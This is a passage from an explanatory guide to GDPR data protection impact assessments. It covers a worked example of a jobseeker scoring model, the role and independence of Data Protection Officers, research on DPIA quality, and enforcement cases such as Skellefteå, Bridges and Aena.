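| The model underrates the needs of women returning from care leave | 3×3=9 | Error tests by group; recalibration | 2×3=6 |
| Caseworkers follow the score unthinkingly | 4×2=8 | Recorded reasons; power to override the score | 2×2=4 |
| A leak exposes the address of someone in hiding | 1×4=4 | No addresses in the file sent for scoring | 1×2=2 |

All three scores are now below 8, but the office has only estimated the reductions and needs evidence for each.

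**Care leave.** An error test by group compares across groups how often the model misses people who need help. Recalibration adjusts the scores so that the same score means the same chance of finding work in each group. The office recalibrates for everyone returning from care leave, men included, so the model does not need data on anyone's sex. The error test does, so the office must add the test to its description of the processing.

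Before the change, the model would have offered counselling to 30% of the women who had returned from care leave and stayed out of work, compared with 46% of everyone who stayed out of work. The office repeats the comparison on records that the vendor did not use for the recalibration. In a group of about 800 women, a true rate of 46% would rarely give a measured rate below 42% by chance, so the office requires at least 42%. It also checks that the change has not disadvantaged any other group, because the number of places is fixed.

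After launch, the evidence is harder to interpret because counselling may itself help people find work. The office can instead look at people who were not offered counselling. If, a year later, women in this group who had returned from care leave are out of work more often than others with the same score, the error persists.

The severity stays at 3 because a woman the model still misjudges loses as much as before. Financial jeopardy is on the Working Party's list of unacceptable consequences, so the office has to explain why it does not consider the remaining risk high. The office also records the DPO's opinion on this point.

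Caseworkers could already depart from the score in theory, but in the trial they almost never did. The office now gives them an explicit power to override it and requires them to record a reason for every decision, including when they follow the score, since otherwise agreeing would be the quickest way to finish a file. At two extra minutes for each of 60,000 people, this takes 2,000 hours a year. If the office does not provide that time, caseworkers will fill in stock phrases.

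The number of overrides is weak evidence, because caseworkers could override scores at random. A better test is to mix 50 old files with deliberately wrong scores into a second trial. The office requires the caseworkers to correct at least 40 of the 50.

To check the measure on addresses, the office inspects a real scoring file, including any free-text notes, and confirms that the vendor has deleted earlier copies. Someone outside the project then tries to locate a few fictional people from the file, because a name and a recent employer may lead to a person almost as reliably as an address.

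The reduction applies only to the scoring file. The office's register still contains every address, and a leak from it could get someone killed. The register would exist without the scoring, so the office covers it in a separate DPIA and says so in the template's box on scope. This is defensible only if the office carries out that second assessment.

Removing addresses also takes away one of the model's inputs, and the model may now do worse. It had placed only 240 more people well than the three-question rule, so the office has to compare the methods again. If the model no longer does better, it fails the necessity test and the office uses the three questions.

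The office approves the model on condition that the measures pass these tests, the model still outperforms the rule, and the office's lawyers confirm that equality law permits any remaining disadvantage for women. No national law in this example requires consultation. If recalibration fails and the office finds nothing better, the care leave risk returns to 9, and the office must consult the regulator or give up the model.

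If the office launches the score, it will review the DPIA after a year, or sooner if unemployment rises sharply, the number of places changes or managers want to use the score for something else. If the vendor retrains the model, the office has to rerun the error tests before using the new version.

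## Who writes the assessment, and what does the Data Protection Officer do?

Most DPIAs need several contributors with different knowledge. The employment office's director approved the scoring model with conditions but could not have written the DPIA alone, because the counselling department knows how caseworkers use a score, the IT staff know where the records go, and only the vendor knows how the model works.

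The controller is responsible for the DPIA, whoever writes it. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines let someone else, inside or outside the organisation, carry out the DPIA, but the controller “remains ultimately accountable for that task”. If the office received a poor DPIA from a consultancy it had paid, the regulator would hold the office responsible. The controller cannot pass the duty to its Data Protection Officer (DPO) either, according to *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, an overview by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing. Helbing adds that people may be able to claim damages if the controller omits a DPIA or does it badly.

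### Who contributes what

The Working Party advised controllers to define and document everyone's role. Its suggestions and the 2026 template lead to roughly this division of work:

- The business unit that wants the processing explains its purpose, the data it needs and how staff will use the results. It can also propose a DPIA, and it should help to validate the finished document.
- The IT department describes the systems and data flows. The chief information security officer, if there is one, helps with the method and with judging whether the residual risk is acceptable.
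- The processor provides information about its own part of the processing.
- Independent experts fill gaps in the staff's knowledge. The Working Party mentioned lawyers, sociologists and specialists in IT, security and ethics.
- A senior official approves the DPIA.

The processor's contribution needs the most preparation. Article 28(3)(f) of the GDPR requires the contract to oblige the processor to help with the DPIA, taking into account “the information available to the processor”. If the employment office's vendor has never measured how often its model fails for different groups, it has no results to share. The office should therefore specify in the contract which tests the vendor will run, what it will disclose about the training data, and how early it will announce a new version.

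The vendor may also want to protect trade secrets. The Working Party accepted that a processor can share useful information without revealing them or exposing security weaknesses. The office does not need the model's source code to assess the risks, but it does need error rates. Because the vendor has a product to sell, the office should also check some of those rates itself, as it did when it compared four methods on its own records.

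Who signs the DPIA affects how freely the organisation can reject a project. The head of the counselling department proposed the score and would find it hard to turn down. The director can compare it with other uses of the same money. But directors rarely read a long DPIA in full, so the office states on the first page that the model placed only 240 more people well than the three-question rule, and that the DPO has doubts about the remaining care leave risk.

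### What the DPO does

Every public authority must have a DPO, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. Any other organisation must have one if its core activities involve large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people, or large-scale processing of special categories of data or criminal records. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor.

Article 35(2) requires a controller that has a DPO to seek the DPO's advice when it carries out a DPIA. Under Article 39(1)(c), the DPO gives this advice “where requested” and monitors whether the controller performs the DPIA as Article 35 requires. The DPO must do this monitoring even if the controller does not ask for advice.

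The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), known as WP 243, recommend that the controller ask the DPO at least:

- whether to carry out a DPIA
- which method to follow
- whether to do the work in-house or outsource it
- which safeguards to apply
- whether the controller has carried out the DPIA correctly, and whether its conclusions comply with the GDPR.

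If the employment office asked for the DPO's advice only on the finished document, it would already have chosen the model and perhaps paid for it. The DPO could still object, but the office would have a strong reason not to listen. The Working Party therefore wants the DPO involved from the earliest possible stage.

Article 38 protects the DPO's independence. The controller must give the DPO the necessary resources and access to the processing. It may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. In the Working Party's view, the controller may not dictate the result of an inquiry, the interpretation of the law or whether to consult the regulator. Forbidden penalties include blocking a promotion or threatening to block one.

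The DPO has no veto, however. If the employment office's DPO thinks that the care leave risk is still high and that the office should consult the regulator, the director may disagree and go ahead. The Working Party wants the controller to justify this in the DPIA, and the DPO should have the chance to put the dissenting view to top management. The DPO may also contact the regulator directly, because the duty of confidentiality does not forbid it.

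In the EDPB's 2026 template, the controller records the DPO's opinion and the action it took in response. The explainer words the second part as a question about how the controller "has implemented" the advice, which seems to imply that it did. A controller that rejected the advice should give its reasons in this part.

### Why the DPO should not write the DPIA

A DPO who writes the DPIA will later have to judge whether it is correct. People tend to miss their own mistakes, and a DPO who chose the safeguards may be reluctant to tell management that they are inadequate.

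Article 38(6) allows the DPO to have other tasks only if they do not cause a conflict of interests. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained this rule in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC, an employee of the German company X-FAB, was both its DPO and the chair of its works council, which represents the staff. The company removed FC as DPO in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and later argued in court that the two posts were incompatible.

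The CJEU held that a conflict of interests may exist if another task would lead the DPO to determine the "objectives and methods of processing personal data". The DPO has to review these independently and so cannot also set them. National courts must decide case by case, looking at the organisation's structure and internal policies, so the CJEU did not rule on whether FC had a conflict.

The case did not concern DPIAs and can be applied to them in two ways. On a narrow reading, a DPO who only drafts the DPIA has no conflict, because someone else decides what to do with the data. But the CJEU also stated more broadly that a DPO cannot take on tasks that “could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO”. Monitoring the DPIA is one of those functions, and writing it makes independent monitoring difficult.

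The broader reading seems more convincing for a complete DPIA, because whoever words the purpose, selects the alternatives for comparison and proposes the safeguards also shapes the processing. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) takes the middle position that a DPO can be significantly involved in drafting but must keep enough independence to evaluate the DPIA and its outcomes.

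### When nobody else can write it

In a small organisation, the DPO may be the only person who understands what a DPIA requires. If a town council with 40 employees barred its DPO from drafting the DPIA, it might get a worse one from someone who had never seen one, or no DPIA at all. The Working Party accepted that a DPO may maintain the controller's record of processing, although the law gives that duty to the controller.

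Vie publique (2024), a French government information site, reports that the French regulator found DPOs in the public sector often working alone, while those in the private sector usually had a team. This shortage of staff explains why DPOs draft DPIAs, but drafting them still creates a conflict, because a DPIA contains judgements that the DPO must later review, whereas a record of processing mostly lists facts.

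A small organisation can keep the roles mostly separate without hiring anyone:

- The DPO explains the method and asks the questions, and the project manager writes the answers.
- If the DPO has to write the text, a manager decides on the purpose, the risk ratings and the safeguards, and the DPIA names that manager.
- Someone who did not work on the draft reviews it. This could be a deputy, an outside lawyer or the DPO of a neighbouring council, who might exchange reviews with the first.
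- The DPIA states who wrote which part, so that a regulator can see where the roles overlapped.

Having someone else review the assessment is the most important of these, because it restores the independent judgement lost when the DPO drafts it. The Working Party also recommends that the controller define the DPO's DPIA tasks precisely, for example in the DPO's contract.

An outside DPO still has a conflict of interest if the same firm writes the DPIAs. The EDPB also describes an external DPO who served both a controller and its processor, which created a conflict because the controller has to monitor the processor. For the same reason, the employment office could not safely share a DPO with its vendor.

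### What regulators found in 2023

The EDPB's report came from a coordinated enforcement action, in which regulators examine the same topic in their own countries and pool the results. In 2023, 25 authorities examined the appointment and position of DPOs. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs, mostly with a common questionnaire, and received 17,490 completed replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs.

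The table shows the median of the national results, which is the middle value when the countries are ranked.

| Answer | Median share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The DPO drafts or carries out DPIAs | 32.9% |
| The DPO monitors the performance of DPIAs | 69.7% |
| The DPO takes part in decisions on processing | 17% |
| The DPO receives instructions on how to do the job | 13.8% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions “very well” | 53.9% |
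| The organisation always documents its reasons for not following the DPO's advice | 34.6% |

Monitoring DPIAs had the lowest score of all the DPO tasks required by the GDPR. In one country, only 31.4% of respondents assigned it to their DPO. Some of the organisations that did not assign it may never have needed a DPIA, and the survey results do not distinguish them from those that neglected the task.

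The figure for drafting does not show whether the DPO wrote the whole DPIA or whether anyone else reviewed it, so it suggests that the conflict is common, but not that a third of organisations break the law.

The survey probably makes organisations look more compliant than they are. Most respondents described their own compliance, and fewer than three in ten of those contacted replied. Answers on compliance were also more positive in countries that questioned a few organisations in formal investigations than in those that ran large surveys. A median across countries gives one with ten replies the same weight as one with 10,257, so the figures describe a typical country rather than a typical organisation.

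A separate EDPS report, *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024), covers DPOs in the EU's own institutions. All 69 DPOs who replied advised on DPIAs, and 26 of them also drafted or carried them out. At least 12 of those 26 must also have monitored the performance of DPIAs, since 55 of the 69 did so.

Lack of support is a likely reason. Of the 69, 21 had no additional staff and 27 had only part-time support. Smaller institutions often had only a part-time DPO with other duties. Many DPOs also struggled to find time to create templates, including those for DPIAs.

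The problem extends beyond the EU institutions. The EDPB reports that an average of 66% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient where authorities surveyed only the public sector, compared with 91% where they surveyed only private organisations. DPOs who have to assess welfare, health and tax systems are therefore more likely to lack time.

Ten of the participating authorities had enforced the rules on DPOs before the action. The Belgian authority adopted eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023, on matters such as conflicts of interest and failure to involve the DPO. The Polish authority fined an organisation partly for leaving its DPO out of processing operations. In the Netherlands, however, findings about the DPO's position were mostly secondary, in cases about something else. This information dates from 2023 or earlier, and practice may have changed since.

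### Asking the people affected

Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives on the planned processing "where appropriate". The Working Party suggested ways to do this, such as a general study, a question to staff representatives or a survey of future customers. Asking people to consent does not count, because someone may agree to processing without having any say in its design.

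The controller should record its reasons if its decision differs from the views it received, or if it decided not to ask for views. The Working Party gave three examples of acceptable reasons for not asking: it would reveal confidential business plans, be disproportionate or be impracticable.

Controllers probably seek these views rarely, because they decide for themselves when this is appropriate, consultation takes time, and almost any commercial project involves some confidential plans. The 2026 template has a field for these views or the reason for not seeking them, but a controller could enter the same sentence in every DPIA.

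The employment office has no good reason not to ask jobseekers for their views, since it has no competitors and meets them every day. A small group that included women returning from care leave might have pointed out early that the office's records count care leave as employment. The office found this error by testing the model, but it had to know which group to look at. Jobseekers could also explain which information they would accept in a score and what they would do if they thought the score was wrong.

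Some jobseekers may hesitate to criticise the office that decides whether they get help. The office could ask an advice centre or an association of unemployed people to collect their answers and pass them on without names.

Caseworkers are data subjects too. The office has decided to record their reasons for every decision. Those records show how each caseworker works, and managers could later use them to judge performance. The office should therefore consult staff representatives before it starts recording.

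### Shared assessments

One DPIA can sometimes serve several controllers, as with the town councils' cameras. Recital 92 of the GDPR mentions common platforms for public bodies and applications that an entire sector introduces.

The Dutch government has commissioned and published DPIAs of Microsoft and Google products that its public bodies use, and has negotiated changes with both companies. A town council would struggle to do the same, because it could not investigate what an office program sends to its maker or persuade a global company to change the program. A central buyer can pay for the technical work once and has more bargaining power. Its DPIA also comes from someone other than the vendor.

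A shared DPIA might establish which data the product collects and which settings limit this. As with a vendor's own DPIA, each controller must still assess its own use of the product and should check that it has applied the recommended settings. The vendor may also change the product, so each controller needs to know which version the DPIA covers.

The Working Party wants joint controllers, which decide together why and how to process data, to define their obligations precisely and to state in the DPIA who is responsible for each measure. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has dealt with a risk.

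### Does the controller mark its own homework?

The objection that controllers judge their own projects applies to the whole DPIA, not only to necessity and proportionality. In *Privacy, Proceduralism and Self-Regulation in Data Protection Law*, Quelle makes a related criticism of data protection law as a whole, arguing that it relies heavily on procedures instead of substantive limits and questioning its ability to restrict what private companies collect. On this view, a company can complete every step of a DPIA and still do what it had planned.

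One reply, from regulatory theory, is that the GDPR's system is a form of "meta-regulation", as Binns (2017) argues in *Data protection impact assessments*. This broadly means that the regulator oversees how organisations regulate themselves, without prescribing each decision. The controller carries out its own assessment, but regulators steer it through lists, guidelines and templates, and can demand the documents, order changes and impose fines.

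This describes the law more accurately than the homework comparison, and it also explains why the controller should do the first assessment. The controller knows its systems and can still change the design, while a regulator would have to learn about each project from the people who want to run it.

However, Binns wrote before the GDPR applied, and an accurate description of the system's design does not prove that the system works. It depends on a real chance that someone will check the controller's assessment. Snap greatly improved its DPIA after the ICO criticised it, but by then the chatbot had been running for months, and the criticism came only because the ICO chose to investigate. Most controllers can expect no such attention, and few request prior consultation.

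Checks inside organisations only partly make up for this. A DPO with enough time, no part in the drafting and direct access to the director makes a one-sided DPIA much harder to produce, but the 2023 figures suggest that many DPOs lack at least one of these. The objection is largely right when the DPO writes the DPIA, nobody consults the data subjects and the controller publishes nothing, because no one independent then sees the reasoning before the processing starts.

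The objection is weaker for the employment office. Its DPO did not write the DPIA, and the office can consult jobseekers and publish a summary. Those steps take far less work than having the regulator assess every project, and they give outsiders something to challenge. If regulators also inspected a sample of DPIAs each year, every controller would have some reason to expect the regulator to read its own.

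### Dividing the tasks

The EDPB suggests that controllers can use a RACI matrix to show who was responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for it inside the organisation. Those consulted give their views before the work is finished, and those informed learn the result.

The employment office, as controller, remains legally responsible for the whole DPIA regardless of the matrix. In the office's version of the matrix, the DPO is accountable only for their own opinion. If the DPO appeared in the first two columns for any other task, the office would need another reviewer for that task.

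| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a DPIA is needed | Project manager in the counselling department | Director | DPO | IT and security staff |
| Describe the processing | Project manager | Director | IT staff, vendor, caseworkers | DPO |
| Assess necessity and proportionality | Project manager, data analyst | Director | DPO, jobseekers | Vendor |
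| Rate the risks | Project manager, security officer | Director | DPO, vendor, jobseekers, caseworkers | IT staff |
| Choose and test the measures | Security officer, data analyst, vendor | Director | DPO, staff representatives | Caseworkers |
| Give an opinion on the finished DPIA | DPO | DPO | Project manager, outside experts | Director |
| Respond to the opinion, decide and sign | Director | Director | DPO | Vendor, caseworkers, jobseekers |
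| Consult the regulator, if the risk stays high | Project manager | Director | DPO, who is also the regulator's contact | Vendor |
| Review the DPIA after launch | Project manager | Director | DPO, vendor, security officer, jobseekers | Caseworkers |

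## How good are the assessments that organisations write?

The case for letting controllers assess their own projects depends on how well they do it. There is little evidence on this, because few organisations publish their DPIAs. Researchers mostly have to ask the people who write them, and regulators tend to read a DPIA only after a complaint or a news story. Both sources suggest that many organisations start their DPIAs too late and pay little attention to how the processing could harm people. Some do better, and some DPIAs have clearly led to changes.

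### What researchers have found

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest overview, and covers privacy impact assessments as well as DPIAs. It draws on 45 studies of assessments in practice, found by searching four research databases in November 2023. Thirty of these reported original research, but only four used surveys. Most of the rest were case studies or interviews, and few explained how the researchers had analysed their material.

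The same complaints recur across the 45 studies. Organisations treated assessments as a formality and changed as little as possible, or began them after the design was fixed. Some worried more about risks to themselves than to the people whose data they held. In other studies, assessments made staff justify the data they collected or helped developers find better ways to handle it.

The review can show which problems occur, but not how common they are, since a problem that appears in ten studies may affect a small share of organisations. It also combines studies from before and after DPIAs became compulsory in the EU, with seventeen dating from 2017 or earlier.

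Friedewald, Schiering and colleagues (2022), in *Data Protection Impact Assessments in Practice*, tested a DPIA method twelve times with start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, corporations and public bodies. Iwaya and colleagues report that, during preparation, the people in charge often turned out to know little about the details of their own processing. Teams overlooked risks outside normal operation, such as the police gaining access to the data, and gave low priority to risks to employees.

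Tests like these can reveal problems that participants would not report in a questionnaire. But an organisation that agrees to take part is probably more willing than most and has researchers to help it, so DPIAs written without that help may well be worse.

The EDPS (2020) survey of EU institutions is unusual because the regulator examined finished DPIAs. The institutions have their own data protection regulation, which contains almost the same duty as Article 35. Forty institutions answered a questionnaire, and the EDPS received 17 complete DPIAs. These ranged from 5 to 55 pages, averaging just over 16. The EDPS considered five pages too short for a meaningful analysis.

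Several institutions have buildings on likely routes for political demonstrations. Filming there might deter people from protesting, a harm that could arise even when the cameras work as planned. Almost all of these institutions' DPIAs on security cameras failed to mention this risk, even though the EDPS's guidance warns of it.

The EDPS also looked at the short checks that institutions use to decide whether they need a DPIA. One institution had ticked "no" for every criterion and written nothing else. Another was collecting information about Covid-19 symptoms among staff and their households. It answered "no" to the question about vulnerable people, although the households could include children. Institutions gave better evidence of their thinking when the form required them to explain each answer.

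Seventeen documents are too few to generalise from, as the EDPS acknowledged. They also date from little more than a year after the duty began to apply to the institutions. The EDPS repeated the survey in 2024, partly because the institutions had made few requests for prior consultation (García Sánchez, 2024, *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*).

**A survey of practitioners.** In March 2025, Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, received 29 usable answers to an anonymous questionnaire, mostly from people in large organisations. DPOs were the largest group. Seventeen respondents rated their organisation's DPIAs as good or very good, and only one rated them as poor. Other answers are harder to reconcile with that confidence:

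- Two of the 29 organisations published their results, and another 12 shared them on request.
- Two never reviewed a DPIA, and only 59% reviewed one because the process had changed.
- Five included a representative of the data subjects in the team.
- Lack of time was among the biggest challenges for 59%, second only to the complexity of the processing (79%).

Hansen and colleagues suggest that, on a strict reading of the law, the 41% who did not name a change in the process as a reason for review would be in breach. Some of them may catch such changes in an annual review, so the share actually in breach could be lower.

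For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Twelve had no explicit criterion for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Nine considered completeness a sign of quality, for example whether the form answered all the questions. Completeness does not show whether the answers are true, and one privacy engineer said accuracy was hard to judge without testing.

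The two groups of respondents are different, but if nearly half of experienced professionals have no standard for a good DPIA, the survey's ratings of "good" may mean little more than that the form is complete and nobody has complained.

Several interviewees said organisations usually treated the DPIA as an afterthought. Of the 21 who discussed involving data subjects, 11 said this happened rarely or never. Six said nobody reviewed a DPIA after it was finished. Some interviewees checked whether the promised measures were in place, but others had little or no way to find out.

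Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and do not claim that the results apply to organisations in general. Some participants worked outside the EU, where a privacy assessment may be voluntary.

The recent studies rely on what dozens of people chose to report. Professionals who volunteer to talk about DPIAs are probably more interested in them than average. If so, the typical DPIA is likely to be worse than these studies suggest. No supervisory authority appears to have published a study that grades a random sample of DPIAs.

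### What regulators and courts have faulted

Enforcement cases show individual DPIAs in much more detail, but they are an even less typical sample. The Swedish regulator, for example, investigated a school after media reports about its cameras. Biometric data and public bodies dominate the best-known cases, probably because they attract complaints. The cases show what counts as a failure but give little evidence of how often DPIAs fail.

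| Case | Elements at fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School in Skellefteå, Sweden, 2019 | Necessity and proportionality; risks | Fine of 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) |
| South Wales Police, 2020 | Risks; measures | Court of Appeal held the use of face recognition unlawful |
| UK Home Office, GPS tags, 2024 | Necessity and proportionality; risks | Enforcement notice and formal warning |
| Snap's My AI, UK, closed 2024 | Description; risks (provisional findings) | No order, after Snap revised the DPIA |
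| Aena, Spanish airports, 2025 | Necessity and proportionality | Fine of about €10 million and suspension of the processing |
| FC Barcelona, Spain, 2026 | Description; risks | Fine of €500,000 |

Some controllers write no DPIA at all. In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced face recognition for canteen payments without one. The school had not consulted its roughly 1,200 pupils, their parents or its DPO before the launch.

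### Faulty descriptions

The DPIAs of Snap and FC Barcelona both left out important facts about the data the organisations used. A regulator can find such omissions by comparing a DPIA with the controller's contracts, its privacy notice or the system itself.

Such a fault is also easier to correct than a weak justification, which may be weak because the controller has no good reason to give. Snap submitted a much fuller DPIA within two months of the ICO's provisional findings, because its engineers already knew what the chatbot did with the data.

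### Unproven necessity

The school board in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used a camera and face recognition software to record the attendance of 22 students for a few weeks. According to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, the board estimated that automatic registration would save 17,280 hours of work a year. The board based this figure on the ten minutes a teacher would normally need to register each class, so it described the benefit of a permanent system, while the trial covered one class.

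The students and their guardians had consented, but the regulator did not accept this as a valid legal basis, because students depend on the school and cannot refuse freely. It also found that the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways. The board's risk assessment did not examine the risks to the students' rights or whether the processing was proportionate to its purpose. Gaidis, in *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by the Skellefteå Municipality School Board*, lists breaches of the rules on data minimisation and sensitive data, and of Articles 35 and 36, which set out the duties to carry out a DPIA and consult the regulator.

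The fine was Sweden's first under the GDPR (Swedish DPA, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, 2019). It was 2% of the 10 million kronor maximum for a Swedish public authority. Saving teachers' time was a real benefit, but a better DPIA would have had to compare facial recognition with other ways to save the same time, such as letting students sign in with a card.

The UK Home Office made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In a pilot that ended in December 2023, it used GPS ankle tags to track up to 600 migrants on immigration bail around the clock. The ICO had been in contact with the Home Office since August 2022, after the campaign group Privacy International raised concerns. In March 2024 the ICO found that the Home Office had not adequately assessed how intrusive the tracking was or whether a less intrusive method would work. The Home Office had also not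 properly considered that many of these people were vulnerable, for instance because of their journey to the UK or limited English.

The ICO ordered the Home Office to improve its policies and privacy information for the data it still held, and warned that any new scheme on the same basis would break the law. The pilot had already ended, so the finding came too late to prevent the tracking of the people who had worn the tags.

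In November 2025 Spain's AEPD fined Aena, the company that runs most of the country's airports, about €10 million for using face recognition without a valid DPIA. Aena had written assessments of its boarding system, but the AEPD found that they did not justify identifying passengers by searching a store of many people's face data when less intrusive designs were available. The EDPB gave similar reasoning in its 2024 opinion on airports. The AEPD also suspended the processing until Aena had a valid DPIA. Aena disagreed and said it would appeal.

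We can infer little about the quality of Aena's and Skellefteå's DPIAs by comparing their fines, because Aena is a large listed company, Sweden caps fines for public authorities, and Skellefteå's trial involved one class.

### Overlooked risks and missing measures

Courts rarely examine a DPIA in detail. The main exception is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police used cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and compared them with a list of people it was looking for. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the cameras had probably scanned, challenged this with support from the campaign group Liberty.

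The relevant duty came from section 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which applies to police work. It requires a description of the processing, an assessment of its risks, and measures to address them, but does not list necessity and proportionality as a separate element.

The court of first instance had accepted the force's DPIA, which Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* describes as having "just about passed muster". The appeal judgment quotes that court's test, which set a low bar. A DPIA would fail if the controller approached the task on a footing that was "demonstrably false, or in a manner that is clearly lacking".

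The Court of Appeal disagreed about the result, holding that the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The interference with privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Because the DPIA had assumed that it was, the court found that the DPIA had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights and contained no measures against those created by the excessive discretion.

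Tomlinson (2020) reports in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had also breached its duty to consider equality. It had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. A careful risk assessment would have raised this question before the first deployment.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same DPIA, which shows how much depends on the legal question behind it. The Court of Appeal objected mainly to the DPIA's mistaken legal starting point, rather than to its form or level of detail. Most project teams could not have spotted that error by filling in a better template, though a specialist lawyer might have.

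The controller failed to plan measures because it had failed to see the risk. This may explain why few cases are about measures alone. A controller that has overlooked a risk cannot plan how to reduce it, and a regulator will usually criticise the earlier mistake first.

### Does a faulty DPIA make the processing unlawful?

If a missing DPIA makes the processing unlawful, the controller could face more than a larger fine. People can demand that a controller erase data it has processed unlawfully, so everyone in the database could ask for erasure on that ground alone.

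No judgment of the EU's Court of Justice appears to decide this point. The closest is *UZ v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), in which an asylum seeker objected to how the German migration office had handled an electronic file, allegedly without keeping a complete record of its processing or making the required agreement with a joint controller. The Court held that breaches of these two duties did not make the processing unlawful for the purposes of erasure. Lawfulness depends mainly on whether the controller has one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR.

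The duty to carry out a DPIA is in the same chapter of the GDPR as those two duties, so the same reasoning probably applies to it. There is a good argument for treating it differently, because a DPIA must come before the processing. A controller can complete a missing record later without affecting the people concerned, but the purpose of a DPIA is to decide whether and how to begin processing. Someone whose data should never have been collected may reasonably feel that the missing DPIA was more than a formal breach. The Court could accept that argument, but its wording in *UZ* leaves little room for it.

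The Court dealt more directly with a missing DPIA in *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024), where a German citizen argued that the EU regulation requiring fingerprints in identity cards was invalid because the legislature had not carried out a DPIA. The Court held that Article 35 did not apply, because the legislature was not itself processing any data when it adopted the regulation. The Court therefore did not have to consider what happens when a controller fails to carry out a required DPIA.

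*Bridges* does not settle the question either. The Court of Appeal found the DPIA defective because the face recognition unlawfully interfered with privacy, not the other way round.

In practice, the difference is often small. A regulator can stop the processing without deciding whether the missing DPIA made it unlawful, as the AEPD did with Aena. A controller that cannot show in its DPIA why the processing is necessary may also lack a valid legal ground, because most of the grounds in Article 6 apply only to necessary processing. The question matters most when the processing would have passed every other test, for instance when a hospital has a sound reason to use a new records system but forgot to assess it first. *UZ* suggests that this omission could expose the hospital to a fine but would not require it to erase its patients' data.

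### Are DPIAs just paperwork?

Many of the people who write DPIAs think the assessments are often poor. One respondent to the EDPS survey reported that “The controller does not see any benefit in performing a DPIA”, and that controllers complied only because the DPO insisted. Another had seen risks “toned down”. A privacy engineer whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed preferred threat modelling because privacy assessments were “just not substantial enough”. A consultant said that the completed DPIA was not shared even inside the organisation and was eventually forgotten.

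The enforcement cases support this view to some extent. The Home Office, Aena and South Wales Police all had a DPIA and still went ahead with intrusive technology. The DPIAs may even have reassured managers that someone had dealt with the privacy issues.

Other evidence is more favourable. Two of the interviewed professionals said that they stop a project or block an activity if the risks are too high. Some of the EU institutions told the EDPS that doing the assessments had helped controllers identify risks and improve the processing. These are people's accounts of their own work, and neither study checked them against the finished systems. They are still useful, because a project that an organisation abandons at the planning stage leaves no complaint, fine or judgment for an outsider to find.

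Public cases offer stronger evidence. Germany published the DPIA for its Covid-19 contact tracing app, the Corona-Warn-App, in June 2020, shortly before the app itself. Publication made it possible for Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2025) to examine the DPIA in *Analysis and constructive criticism of the official data protection impact assessment*. They found very significant weaknesses in the first version, which, for example, touched only briefly on the organisation running the system as a possible threat to people's data. They also found that the DPIA had improved immensely since then.

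A missing DPIA delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard, which was planned for June 2023. Google postponed the release after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that it had not yet seen a DPIA or had a detailed briefing. Bard launched in July with clearer information for users and more control over their data. The Commission's questions led to these changes, but the missing DPIA gave it a specific reason to intervene before the launch.

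The Dutch government's shared assessments of Microsoft and Google products went further, because they led to negotiated changes. A Dutch privacy adviser told Wairimu and colleagues about a similar approach. Buyers can negotiate before any single organisation is exposed to a fine, and can secure the right to send in independent auditors, who can check whether the supplier deletes data when it promised to.

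Snap is a less clear example. The ICO found that the company had reviewed the risks of My AI more thoroughly, and it was satisfied with the safeguards. But the chatbot remained available throughout the investigation, and the clearest improvement was in the written assessment. Revising it may have made Snap reconsider some of its choices, but it may equally have recorded decisions the company had already made.

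In all four cases, someone outside the project team who could cause trouble for the controller read the DPIA or asked for it: independent critics in Germany, regulators in Ireland and the UK, and a large customer in the Netherlands. This pattern partly reflects which cases become public, since nobody hears about a DPO who quietly persuades a manager to drop a data field. Still, it fits what the researchers found about ordinary DPIAs, where few outsiders are involved, few people check the measures and regulators are unlikely to ask for the DPIA. Seven of the 26 interviewees complained of weak enforcement.

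Timing seems to matter as much. The Irish regulator intervened before the launch, when Google could still change the product at a modest cost, whereas the ICO issued its finding on the GPS tags after the pilot had ended.

The criticism that DPIAs are just paperwork is therefore fair for a large share of them, probably including most of those that start late and that nobody outside the project reads. That is not a reason to abolish the duty to carry them out. Without a DPIA, the Irish regulator would have had less to ask for, and the German critics would have had to work out the app's risks from scratch.

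Comparing a project's first plan with the system that went live, and asking which differences came from the DPIA, would be a better test than opinions or fines. For the invented employment office, the DPIA's effect would be easy to see because the first plan used health data and addresses and the final one did not. Real organisations could keep the same record with very little effort by saving the first draft. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a large number of projects.

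## How do the four elements apply to an AI system?

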